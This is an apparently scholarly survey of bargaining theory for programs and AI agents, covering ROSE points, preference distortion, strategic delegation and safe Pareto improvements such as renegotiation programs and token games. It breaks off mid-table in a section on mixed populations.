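3. Player 1's favourite deal gives player 1 exactly U₁, and gives player 2 no more than the first of these two points does. The same holds for player 2's favourite deal and the second point.
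4. The average of the two favourite deals therefore gives neither player more than the halfway point, which is the ROSE point.

The Nash solution does not guarantee this. In the lopsided problem, the coin toss gives (1/2, 3/4), so player 2 prefers it to the Nash solution, which gives player 2 only 1/2.

In more general games without side payments, where the players' actions affect each other, a ROSE point might not exist. Diffractor proved an existence theorem for a broad class of rules, but ROSE violates one of its conditions. That condition requires that a player whose utility has zero weight in the imaginary currency still earn something if it can benefit others. ROSE gives a player who helps others only the minimum it would accept, which shrinks to zero as the weight on its utility does.

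*looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions*, a short question posted by a reader, suggests a version between the two extremes, in which players can pay each other but part of each payment is lost. It also suggests letting players move several times in varying orders. The post doesn't develop either idea.

### Bargaining again over what is left

When a bargaining problem has several ROSE points, Diffractor proposes another round of bargaining. The players first guarantee each player the payoff from that player's worst ROSE point, which raises the disagreement point much as in Anbarci and Yi's procedure. In the symmetric problem, each player is guaranteed 1/2, and the remaining problem has new ROSE points that are closer together.

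| Round | Guaranteed to each player | ROSE points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (0.500, 0.750), (0.667, 0.667), (0.750, 0.500) |
| 2 | 0.500 | (0.625, 0.688), (0.667, 0.667), (0.688, 0.625) |
| 3 | 0.625 | (0.656, 0.672), (0.667, 0.667), (0.672, 0.656) |

Three ROSE points remain after every round, but the gap between the guarantee and 2/3 shrinks by three-quarters each time. The players could stop after a few rounds and lose almost nothing. Diffractor noted that Harsanyi had suggested a second round of bargaining for the same problem in games with several CoCo solutions. Diffractor had not proved that the process always works for ROSE, and didn't know how to run it with more than two players.

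A reader objected that this only moves the problem up a level, because even if the amounts in dispute become tiny, one obstinate player could still threaten to destroy everything unless it gets its favourite ROSE point. Diffractor replied that if talks fail in the third round, the players fall back on the guarantees they have already made.

That works if both players have made the guarantees. But player 1 could submit a program that makes none and accepts only (3/4, 1/2), which returns the fallback to (0, 0). Diffractor advised using Yudkowsky's cap in this case. If player 2 thinks (2/3, 2/3) is fair, it can accept the demand with probability just under 8/9, which holds player 1's average just below 2/3. Player 2 then averages about 0.44, whereas it would get 0.5 by always accepting.

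As usual, the cap is weak against a player that has already committed to its demand. Player 1 can also defend the demand on the grounds that (3/4, 1/2) is a ROSE point, and cap player 2 accordingly. In this problem, symmetry gives player 2 a good argument for the middle point. When an asymmetric problem has several ROSE points, both players can claim to be following the rule while refusing each other's proposals.

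## Building agents with convenient preferences

Two players who agree on a division rule can still manipulate its inputs. Every division rule uses the players' utility functions, so if a rule gives a player more for having one utility function than another, the player gains by claiming to have the first.

### The price of being risk-averse

Suppose two players divide one unit of a good and get nothing if they don't agree. Player 1 values its share x at x^a, and player 2 values its share 1 − x at (1 − x)^b. Both always want more, so the exponents describe only their attitude to risk. A player with an exponent of 1 is indifferent between half the unit for certain and a coin toss for all of it. With an exponent of 1/2, a quarter for certain is as good as the coin toss, because √(1/4) = 1/2.

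The Nash solution maximises the product of these payoffs. The logarithm of the product is a ln x + b ln(1 − x). Its slope, a/x − b/(1 − x), is zero when

x = a/(a + b).

If a is 1/2 and b is 1, player 1 gets 1/3. If player 1 passes as linear (an exponent of 1), it gets 1/2. Its true payoff rises from √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 to √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, while player 2's payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

Kıbrıs sets out the resulting game, in which each player chooses what to claim. These are player 1's shares:

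| | Player 2 claims exponent 1 | Player 2 claims exponent 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 claims exponent 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Player 1 claims exponent 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each player does better by claiming an exponent of 1, whatever the other does. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) showed that this holds generally for a single good, provided that nobody may claim to enjoy risk. The players therefore all claim to be indifferent to risk and split the good equally. This benefits the more risk-averse player, who would get less than half if both reported their preferences truthfully.

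Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, questions the proviso, seeing no reason why players who lie about their utility would limit themselves to risk-averse lies. If they can instead claim any increasing function, and a coin toss for the whole unit decides the outcome when their claims are incompatible, there are many equilibria. In an example equivalent to the one above, player 1 can end up with any share from 1/4 to 1/2, which are exactly the shares that both players like at least as much as the coin toss.

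The player who commits first can then choose among them. Player 2 could claim to love risk so much that it values three-quarters of the unit only half as much as the whole. The Nash solution always gives a player at least half of its highest claimed payoff, so player 1 can get at most a quarter of the unit from a deal, and the coin toss is no better. The players therefore race to commit again, this time to utility functions instead of demands.

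### What survives when everyone distorts

With several goods, players can also lie about which ones they prefer, but the result can still be surprisingly good. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) proved that an equilibrium of this distortion game gives the allocation the players would reach if they had equal incomes and bought the goods at market-clearing prices. This holds for a class of rules that includes both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

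Suppose there is one unit of cake and one of wine. At equal prices, player 1 would always spend three-quarters of its income on cake, and player 2 three-quarters of its income on wine. The market would give player 1 three-quarters of the cake and a quarter of the wine, and player 2 the rest. In the distortion game, both players claim to care only about the total amount of cake and wine they get. Any rule in Sobel's class must then give player 2 at least one unit, half of the total. That leaves player 1 at most one unit, and its favorite mixture of that size is three-quarters cake and a quarter wine. It can't gain by changing its claim, and neither can player 2.

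*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extended the result to more players and to every Pareto optimal rule that leaves nobody worse off than without a deal. So if everyone distorts their preferences, the choice between such rules may matter less than it seemed in the earlier disputes. But the game has other equilibria, some of which waste part of what is available.

### Code exposes a lie but not a design

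Programs that read each other's code can catch a simple lie. If player 1's program claims to maximise x but actually maximises √x, player 2's program can detect the mismatch. Player 1 can avoid this by submitting a program that really does maximise x. Nothing in that code is false, and it still secures half the unit for its risk-averse owner. A risk-neutral owner might have submitted the same code, so player 2's program cannot tell from the code whether player 1 is risk-averse.

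ROSE has the same weakness. In the game with Selfish and Helpful, Bob can build an agent that really values Selfish at 60 instead of 40. He then gains as much as he would by lying to Alice, without having to persuade her.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) studies the same incentive in learning algorithms. Users tell their agents what to value, then let the agents play each other repeatedly. A user can gain by misreporting their utility to their own agent. But in two-by-two games where the players' interests are opposed, both users get the same equilibrium payoffs as if both had told the truth, even when neither does.

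How much an owner can gain by misreporting to an agent depends on what the agent is able to do. According to *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), an owner who misreports is in effect choosing among the actions that some report would make the agent take. In 60,000 random games, restricting the owner to those actions lowered the average gain from the best change of action from 1.64 to 1.17.

The limit also depends on how the agent works. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, owners do best to report their true values if their agents bid exactly what they report. If the agents learn how to bid by minimising regret, honest reporting is best in a first-price auction instead. So when players are free to choose what kind of agent will apply a rule, the rule can't be called truthful without specifying the agent.

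### Choosing who bargains

Economists call this strategic delegation, and they studied it in people long before anyone applied it to programs. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed that if players hire agents under contracts that everyone can see, suitable contracts can make any Pareto optimal outcome of the original game the only subgame perfect equilibrium (an equilibrium in which every later choice is also a best response). As with Tennenholtz's folk theorem, delegation makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine which deal the players should aim for.

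Each owner would like its own agent to be hard to please. Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, found that the best contract pays the agent a small share of any deal and a high reward for failing to reach one. Suppose player 1's agent earns 10% of what it wins, or 0.05 if talks fail, and everyone is indifferent to risk. The Nash solution maximises

(0.1x − 0.05)(1 − x),

which gives x = 3/4. Player 1 pays its agent 0.075 and keeps 0.675, instead of the 0.5 it would get by bargaining in person.

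Player 1 can also win 3/4 of the unit without paying a program, by writing one that values failure as much as half the unit. If both players do this, the only deal both programs will accept is an equal split, so neither player gains. If both programs value failure at slightly more than half the unit, no deal satisfies both and the players get nothing.

Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, shows how delegation can backfire even when the agents do reach a deal. Two nations each divide their resources between a private good and a public good that benefits both, such as lower carbon emissions. Each nation appoints a citizen to negotiate. The results depend on who decides what to do if talks fail:

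- If the nations' leaders take that decision themselves, both do better than if there had been no negotiations. But at least one does worse than if both leaders had negotiated in person.
- If the negotiators take it, each leader appoints someone who cares less about the public good, because that person would produce less of it after a breakdown. The resulting deal provides too little of the public good, and both nations may end up worse off than without negotiations.

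A submitted program is like the more powerful negotiator, because it also determines what its owner does if there is no deal.

Secrecy reduces this advantage but doesn't always remove it. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations where delegation works as a commitment even though the other side can't observe it. In *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (Burtraw, 1993), owners communicate their instructions imperfectly, which sometimes keeps their agents from agreeing. This imprecision also weakens the Nash solution's sensitivity to risk attitudes but doesn't eliminate it.

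### Looking past the agent to its owner

One remedy is to bargain with an agent as if it had its maker's preferences. Player 2's program would treat player 1's linear agent as though it had an exponent of 1/2 and offer it 1/3, so player 1 would gain nothing by building that agent.

The remedy requires player 2 to know who made the agent and what the maker wanted, and neither has to appear in the code. If the maker was itself a program, someone may have designed its preferences too, so player 2 must trace the chain of makers back to its start. If an agent has modified itself, player 2 must find out its original preferences instead of its maker's. Segendorff's negotiators already had convenient preferences when their leaders picked them, so player 2 must also find out whom an agent represents.

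Preferences can also change for innocent reasons. If player 1 has simply become less worried about risk, a rule that holds it to its old utility function gives it too little. Player 2 would need to know why the change happened, and strategic players would try to make their changes look innocent.

### Letting a random player decide

A different approach is to find a rule that leaves nothing to gain by lying. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that few such rules exist among schemes that turn people's rankings of the alternatives into a lottery over them. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting a ranking, the scheme must be a random mixture of procedures in which only one person affects the result and procedures that allow only two possible results. If the scheme also guarantees a Pareto optimal outcome, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws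 one person at random and carries out their favourite alternative. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the analysis to procedures in which players can do more than report a ranking.

Random dictatorship removes the reason to build an agent with convenient preferences, as well as the reason to lie. An owner who might win the draw wants an agent that chooses what the owner would choose, and the agent's preferences don't affect the outcome if the owner loses.

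The rule is inefficient. When two players divide one unit, it amounts to a coin toss for the whole unit. With exponents of 1/2 and 1, each player's average payoff is 1/2. The Nash solution gives them 0.58 and 0.67, so both would prefer it. The toss is therefore not Pareto optimal, although either result is once it has happened. Gibbard proved that if the lottery must also be efficient, the only rule left is an ordinary dictatorship, in which the same person always decides.

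Armstrong (2013) made a similar point about bargaining in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*. Under a few further assumptions, every system with Pareto optimal outcomes has some situations in which liars can exploit it, even if it first uses the reported utilities to set a disagreement point.

Programs that read each other's code might not stick to random dictatorship, because each could promise to leave the other more if chosen as dictator, provided the other promises the same. They would then have to bargain over how much the dictator should leave the other, and their preferences would matter again.

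### Disclosure with conditions attached

The most developed proposal lets players prove what their preferences are, but only to those who have committed to use the information properly. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates why this condition is needed. Two countries dispute a territory, and country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could invite inspectors to check, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack.

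Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong country 2 wins with probability 80% and a weak one with probability 40%, so a strong one accepts no less than 0.7 and a weak one no less than 0.3. If country 1 thinks country 2 is equally likely to be strong or weak, its best offer is 0.3. It then gets 0.7 from a weak opponent and averages 0.1 in a war against a strong one, for an overall average of 0.4. Offering 0.7 would give it only 0.3. So the countries fight whenever country 2 is strong, although both would prefer a peaceful split that gives 0.8 to country 2. An inspection would avert the war, but a strong country 2 may refuse one because of its weak point.

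Under conditional disclosure, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has already committed to the peaceful split and to leaving the weak point alone. In general, each player submits a device that reads the other devices and then decides what to reveal and how to act:

1. If all the devices are the agreed ones, the players reveal their private information to one another and carry out the deal chosen for it.
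2. If one player submits a different device, the others share their information among themselves but not with that player, and punish it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs of this game are exactly those that are feasible and give each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect under the harshest punishment. An earlier theorem by Forges, for players that couldn't prove anything about themselves, also required that nobody gain by lying under the deal. That condition can rule out every efficient deal. Dropping it makes the honest Nash solution an equilibrium in the example with exponents of 1/2 and 1. Player 1 would still like to pass as linear, but it can't prove something false, and refusing to disclose would leave it with nothing instead of 1/3.

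The theorem relies on strong assumptions: disclosures must be verifiable, and the players must start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is and share a trustworthy source of random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a program version, based on Oesterheld's grounded FairBot, that doesn't require exact copies. Like grounded FairBot, it sometimes cooperates unconditionally, which makes it slightly exploitable. If the probability of this is set at 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff by switching to another program.

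Sharing source code could also reveal the private information before anyone has agreed to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing that information separately, or letting copies of the programs inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. They acknowledge that existing institutions and AI systems lack the necessary transparency.

The theorem takes each player's private information as given, which is its main gap when owners design their agents. A linear agent can truthfully prove that it is linear, whatever its owner's preferences are. The devices would have to demand proof of the owner's preferences, which again means looking beyond the code.

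### How much honesty would solve

Two participants in an online discussion of fair bargaining disagreed about how much this matters. One called incentives for honesty "the overwhelming importance-weighted bulk" of the open problems in bargaining theory. The other wasn't very worried, because everyone could read everyone else's mind in the cases that seemed most dangerous.

The first participant answered that mind-reading doesn't deal with successor agents or self-modification. The other meant a more thorough kind of mind-reading, in which a French and a Russian AI could each reconstruct the other's entire history, including its predecessors and every modification. The first participant largely accepted that existing theory would then be enough, provided the agents were trying to bargain well.

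They still disagreed about which problems would remain. The participant who expected full transparency thought the main problem was that different efficient deals favour different players, who might do "various crazy things" to get the one they prefer. The other thought capping solved this, and guessed that rules devised in good faith are similar enough to keep the players close to the Pareto frontier.

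The lopsided bargaining problem casts doubt on that guess. If player 1 believes in the Nash solution and player 2 in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, then under Armstrong's lenient cap player 1 gets a fifth less and player 2 a seventh less than they would by meeting halfway, even with no hidden information.

Complete histories may not settle every question of fact either. A deal can depend on what a player would have done in a situation that never arose, which no record shows directly. And if a human built the first agent in the chain, its history leads back to a person, whose attitude to risk isn't written in any code.

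## Guaranteeing a floor without agreeing on a rule

The proposals so far are rules for how the players should divide their gains. Each has trouble with players who favour another division or distort the facts the rule depends on. In a different approach, the players don't have to agree on a division. They make the demands they would have made anyway, and change only what happens when those demands conflict.

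### An improvement that needs no forecast

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. If both commissions demand the desert with armies, a devastating war follows. A country with an army can invade one without, so raising an army is always the better choice.

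The parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do. They can still improve the outcome by giving both commissions new instructions:

1. Don't raise an army.
2. Treat a clash between two unarmed demands as though it were as bad as war.

Under the old instructions, a commission in effect chose between demanding and refraining, with an army in either case. It now makes the same choice without an army, and it should choose the same way because the payoffs it is told to pursue haven't changed. If the commissions would have gone to war, they now make incompatible demands without armies, which does no damage. Otherwise the countries do as well as before. Each parliament's new instructions apply only if the other parliament gives the same ones, since a country that disarmed alone would invite invasion.

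A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how players bargain that leaves each player at least as well off as before, however they would have bargained. To show that the new instructions qualify, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an action if another is better whatever the other side does. They also assume that the commissions play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the units of the payoffs.

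In some games, one player can make such a change alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. Robot 1 always has an incentive to steal it, so robot 2 guards it, which slows both robots down. If robot 1's owner commits robot 1 not to steal, robot 2 no longer needs to guard the resource. The owner must also adjust robot 1's goals so that the robots' other dispute, over which project to work on, has the same structure as before.

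DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives two more examples. Under *simulated conflict*, the players bargain as usual, but if talks fail they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. With a *surrogate goal*, a player builds an agent that cares about something its owner doesn't value, to draw threats away from what the owner does value.

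Suppose Bob threatens to burn Alice's property unless she pays. Alice could hand the negotiation to an agent that also cares about a worthless token and is slightly more willing to pay to protect the token than her property. Bob then does better by threatening the token. If the agent pays, the result is much the same as before. If it refuses, Bob destroys the token and Alice loses nothing. This surrogate goal makes failed threats harmless, but Bob still profits from being able to make threats, so it doesn't remove the reward for preparation.

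### Disagreeing about the improvement

There may be several safe Pareto improvements, and the players may favour different ones. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) gives the example of replacing a war with a lottery. One country accepts only a lottery that matches its chance of winning the war, and the other accepts only an even lottery. If the war is destructive enough, both countries prefer either lottery to fighting, but if each commits to its own lottery, they fight anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It is the original bargaining problem again, now over which safe Pareto improvement to use.

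Their parliaments also make no forecasts. A player who forecasts that the other side will back down may see little reason to agree to anything.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, address both problems. Their players maximise their average payoff given their own beliefs about what programs the others will submit, and those beliefs may be wrong. In one example, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot:

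| What the assistants choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each player thinks the other will probably submit a program that asks for its own favourite slot but gives way to an opponent that never gives way. The best reply is a program that never gives way. If both players reason like this, their programs choose different slots and both players get nothing. Each player has chosen the best program given its beliefs, a situation that DiGiovanni and colleagues call a subjective equilibrium.

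### Programs that renegotiate

A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary program, the default, and adds a second stage:

1. If the opponent's program doesn't renegotiate, play the default.
2. Otherwise, work out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. If both programs would replace that outcome with the same improvement, carry out the improvement. If not, keep the original outcome.

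In the scheduling game, both programs could replace a failed meeting with Slot 3, which gives each player 1 instead of 0. A player that is willing to renegotiate keeps the same default demands, and DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding the renegotiation stage never lowers its expected payoff, provided it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so.

This version still requires both programs to name the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, much as the capping agents did. If the two sets overlap, a fixed *selection function* picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both players.

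The players must use the same selection function, and they might disagree about which one. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the choice doesn't matter, because any result that is possible under one function is also possible under another if the players change their sets. A player who dislikes a function can accept fewer outcomes. This argument is more convincing than the case for any of the meta-bargaining procedures, where switching procedures could move player 1's payoff from 1 to 2/3. But it assumes that players expect each other to bargain equally hard under every function.

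### Why the offer costs nothing

The method guarantees each player at least their lowest payoff among all the deals on the Pareto frontier. The pair of these lowest payoffs is a floor called the *Pareto meet minimum*. In the scheduling game, the frontier runs from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so the floor is (1, 1).

Suppose Alice has already chosen a renegotiation program and is considering accepting some extra outcomes, which depend on what her program would otherwise get against Bob's. Each extra outcome must give Alice at least the higher of her floor and what she would otherwise get. It must give Bob exactly the higher of his floor and what he would otherwise get. For example, if they would otherwise fail to meet, she adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (3, 1).

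Assume for now that Bob's program accepts the same outcomes as before. There are three possibilities:

- His program accepts none of the extra outcomes. Nothing changes.
- It accepts some of them, and the programs had no deal before. They now carry out one of the extra outcomes, which is at least as good for both players as having no deal.
- It accepts some of them, and the programs already had a deal. Every extra outcome is at least as good for both players as that deal, so a sensible selection function won't pick anything worse for either.

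Alice therefore can't lose by accepting the extra outcomes. She gains if Bob's program accepts one of them and she would otherwise have ended up below her floor. The same is true of Bob, who adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 3). If both players do this, their sets overlap at (1, 1), so they reach the floor without discussing what is fair.

The extra outcomes have to depend on the opponent. Suppose the outcome against one version of Bob's program would be (2, 0.7). If Alice always accepted (1, 1), the selection function might pick it, leaving her with 1 instead of 2. Under the rule above, she adds only outcomes from (2, 1) to (3, 1), none of which is worse for her.

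It would also be risky for Alice to accept anything beyond the extra outcomes. A coin toss between the first two slots is worth 2 to each player. If Bob saw that Alice would accept it, he could stop accepting (3, 1) and get 2 instead of 1. The extra outcomes never give Bob more than the larger of his previous payoff and his floor, so they give him no such reason to reject deals that Alice prefers.

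### The theorem and its limits

DiGiovanni and colleagues' main theorem starts from any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than its floor. If every player adds the extra outcomes, the result is another subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and everyone gets at least the floor. The theorem holds for any number of players and makes several assumptions:

- The players know each other's payoffs and can randomise together.
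- They submit their programs simultaneously. Macé and colleagues add that players must not treat their own choice as meaningful evidence about what the others will choose.
- The programs can read each other's code and verify whether an opponent renegotiates.
- Players are certain that nobody will punish them for renegotiating or for adding the extra outcomes. If an opponent responds to the extra outcomes at all, it does so only by accepting some of them too.
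- Adding outcomes that are better for everyone never leads the selection function to a result that is worse for someone.

The theorem proves only that a player doesn't lose by adding the extra outcomes. To conclude that players will add them, DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a player who is otherwise indifferent prefers to accept more outcomes. That seems reasonable, because a player who sees even a slight chance that the opponent will do the same has a positive reason to add them.

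They also prove that no higher floor is possible under these assumptions. Suppose each player in the scheduling game thinks the other will refuse anything below 1.1 but will probably accept 1.1. Each then offers the other 1.1 and hopes to keep 2.9. Because both programs do this, each player gets only 1.1, although a coin toss would have given each 2 on average. The gap between this result and the floor can be made as small as one likes. Extra rounds of renegotiation don't raise the floor, even if every round must improve on the last, because the players can spread the same small concession over all the rounds.

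### What the floor is worth

The value of the floor depends on how bad the worst efficient deal is compared with having no deal. The table below compares the two in several games. The last column shows the average payoffs from the earlier coin toss, where the winner chooses the deal but must leave the loser its disagreement payoff.

| Game | Demands clash, no floor | Demands clash, with floor | Coin toss |
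|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | −100, −100 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |
| Costly war over 100 units | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Lopsided problem | 0, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 3/4 |
| Dividing a pie of size 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Four-round Prisoner's Dilemma | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 11⅓, 11⅓ |

In Chicken, the worst efficient deal for either player is to swerve alone, which gives −1. If both programs are written to hold out for going straight, the floor leaves each player 99 units better off than a crash would, compared with 102 for the coin toss.

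The floor gives each driver −1, which is worse than the 0 each would get if both swerved. The programs could reach exactly (−1, −1) by both swerving 99% of the time and crashing the other 1%. The floor is below 0 because a fallback of 0 would give a driver more for insisting and failing than for giving way to the other driver, which is worth −1.

In the costly war, a similar example from Macé and colleagues, two countries can divide territory worth 100 units, and a war costs each of them 50. The floor avoids the whole cost of the war, but neither country gets any of the territory's value.

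In the pie game, the floor guarantees each player no more than they get without a deal. One efficient deal gives player 1 the whole pie and another gives it all to player 2, so each player's worst efficient payoff is zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one efficient outcome has player 1 cooperate in every round while player 2 always defects, which gives (0, 20). Each player's worst efficient payoff is therefore 0, well below the 8 it can guarantee itself by defecting.

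A fair rule would do much better than the floor in all these games if the players could agree on one. The floor is close to the result of Armstrong's lenient cap when both players make the greediest claims they can. In the lopsided problem, player 1 would claim that player 2 deserves only 1/2, and player 2 would claim that player 1 deserves nothing, which leads to (0, 1/2). Macé and colleagues note that Yudkowsky's scheme also guarantees the floor if everyone uses it, but Yudkowsky didn't prove that each player would choose to use it. Their main advance is to prove this for their own scheme, and no proposal for a fair division has an equally clear proof that players would adopt it.

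Threats can't lower the floor, because a device that only destroys utility doesn't change which deals are efficient. But threats can still influence the demands, and the floor protects a player only if the two fail to agree. If player 1 can destroy four units of player 2's utility when talks fail, player 2 may still agree to a split of 7 for player 1 and 3 for themselves, instead of 5 each.

### Keeping the old demands

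One could treat the floor as a new disagreement point and apply a fair rule to what remains. In the lopsided problem, the two rules then no longer conflict. Starting from (0, 1/2), the remaining frontier is a straight line, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give (1/2, 3/4).

Player 1 would object, however, because it would get 1 under the original Nash solution and 2/3 under the original Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so a floor that changed its demand in this way would lower its payoff by at least 1/6. The change is safe only if each player keeps the demands it would make under the old disagreement point. Players who disagree about the rule will therefore still disagree about it after securing the floor.

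### When a safety net makes players bolder

Even if a floor leaves each program's demands unchanged, an owner may choose a program that demands more, because failure now does less harm. In Chicken, for example, suppose Alice's program would accept a coin toss worth 2 to each player. Bob can accept the toss or insist on going straight, which gives him 5 if Alice's program gives way. If failure means a crash, he should insist only if he thinks it has more than a 97% chance of working, but with a floor of −1 that threshold drops to 50%.

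Lukas Finnveden raised a problem for the assumption that nobody punishes the extra outcomes. The published program offers these outcomes to any opponent that uses the same kind of renegotiation program, so Bob could accept fewer of the outcomes Alice likes and still fall back on the floor. The natural remedy is for Alice to offer the floor only if Bob doesn't bargain harder because of it. One of the researchers sketched such a fix in a comment but was not very confident that it works. The 2024 summary called the conditions on beliefs "mild", while *Update for readers*, a July 2026 version of the same post, calls them "arguably strong".

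DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda lists this among its open problems. It adds that agents might respond only to whether an opponent uses safe Pareto improvements, not to the details of its program, and bargain harder against those that do. Making the offer conditional wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

The agenda considers two ways of stating what it means not to bargain harder:

- **Participation independence:** An agent makes the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part in the improvement.
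- **Foreknowledge independence:** An agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that its opponent wouldn't take part.

An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first standard. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that its opponent wouldn't take part, because the prospect of a milder outcome if bargaining fails has already led it to demand more. In the simultaneous setting, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough to make the improvement worthwhile for each player. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter standard is also necessary.

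It is also an open question whether the main argument holds when agents don't commit simultaneously. An agent that moves first might influence what others commit to, as in the commitment races described earlier. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the argument may still hold, but this still needs checking.

The theorem also assumes that programs can verify how an opponent would have responded to a different program. Outside a program game, this may be much harder than checking what the opponent actually did. A surrogate goal might help, since the other side would only need to verify that the agent's goals had changed. But the owner may have to adopt the goal before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise an agent with nothing to lose from the threats could set the demands.

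The agenda mainly concerns powerful AI systems, and warns that early commitments could rule out these improvements later. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if no humans were left to approve it. A later post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists three reasons an agent might still opt out: taking part may encourage higher demands, opting out may signal aggressiveness, and the players may favour different improvements.

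### Promises that others can check afterwards

Most people and institutions can't show each other their source code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises whose breach others can detect afterwards. Courts or concern for reputation could enforce such promises.

Players can promise not to use certain actions, though finding out whether a suitable set of actions exists is computationally hard in general. Or they can play a *token game*, in which they write moves on pieces of paper and reveal them at the same time. These moves have no effect by themselves, but the players have promised in advance what they will do in the real game for each combination of moves.

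*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds side payments. In its version of Chicken, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede without payment, because swerving is always better for it. But 8 is the highest total payoff in the game, so conceding is useful if player 1 pays for it.

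| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only player 1 dares in the token game, for example, player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 pays it 3, which gives (5, 3). If both dare, they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each gets −2 on average. Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as in the original game and should make the same moves. Both can therefore agree to the token game even if each expects to win the contest.

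When the players have no action like conceding, they may be able to use an outside investor. The highest total in this game is then 6, and a crash gives a total of −18. The players sell the investor a promise never to crash and share the proceeds in advance. If both dare in the token game, they choose actions that total 6 instead of crashing and pay the investor the difference of 24, split so that each still ends up with −9. If the investor expects each player to dare one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the promise is worth 24/36 = 2/3. Selling it raises the players' average total from 5⅓ to 6, the most they could have achieved. The improvement is safe for the players, but the investor takes an ordinary gamble.

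Sauerberg and Oesterheld used random two-player games to test the methods that don't need an investor, with 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced larger improvements than earlier methods, and produced them much more often. They also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because payments let the players shift gains between them.

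The version of Chicken with conceding shows why. Another valid token game adds 2 to player 1's payoff in every outcome and leaves player 2's unchanged. A third does the reverse. Neither player does worse under any of the three token games than without one, but they still have to decide who gets the extra two units.

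## Whether a rule spreads through a mixed population

A rule may be stable only once everyone follows it. A programmer who doesn't know which programs theirs will meet has to consider that perhaps only some of them follow the rule, so it may never spread to the whole population.

### Modest, fair and greedy players

Suppose two players divide a cake by each naming a share at the same time. If the shares add up to more than the whole cake, both players get nothing. Each player in a large population always makes the same demand: modest players ask for 1/3, fair players for 1/2 and greedy players for 2/3. They meet at random. If m, f and g are the proportions of the three types, their average payoffs are:

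- **Modest:** 1/3, because a demand for 1/3 never clashes with another.
- **Fair:** (1 − g)/2, because fair players get nothing from greedy ones.
- **Greedy:** 2m/3, because greedy players succeed only against modest ones.

If everyone is fair, each player gets 1/2. A modest newcomer would get 1/3 and a greedy one nothing, so the all-fair population is stable.

A population that is half modest and half greedy is also an equilibrium. Both types average 1/3, and a fair newcomer would average only 1/4. If the greedy players became more common, they would earn less than the modest ones and their share would fall again. This population wastes a third of the cake on average, because greedy pairs get nothing and modest pairs leave a third uneaten.

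Suppose a fraction f of the players are fair and the rest are evenly split between modest and greedy. A fair player then averages (1 + f)/4 and a greedy one averages (1 − f)/3.

| Proportion of fair players | Modest | Fair | Greedy |
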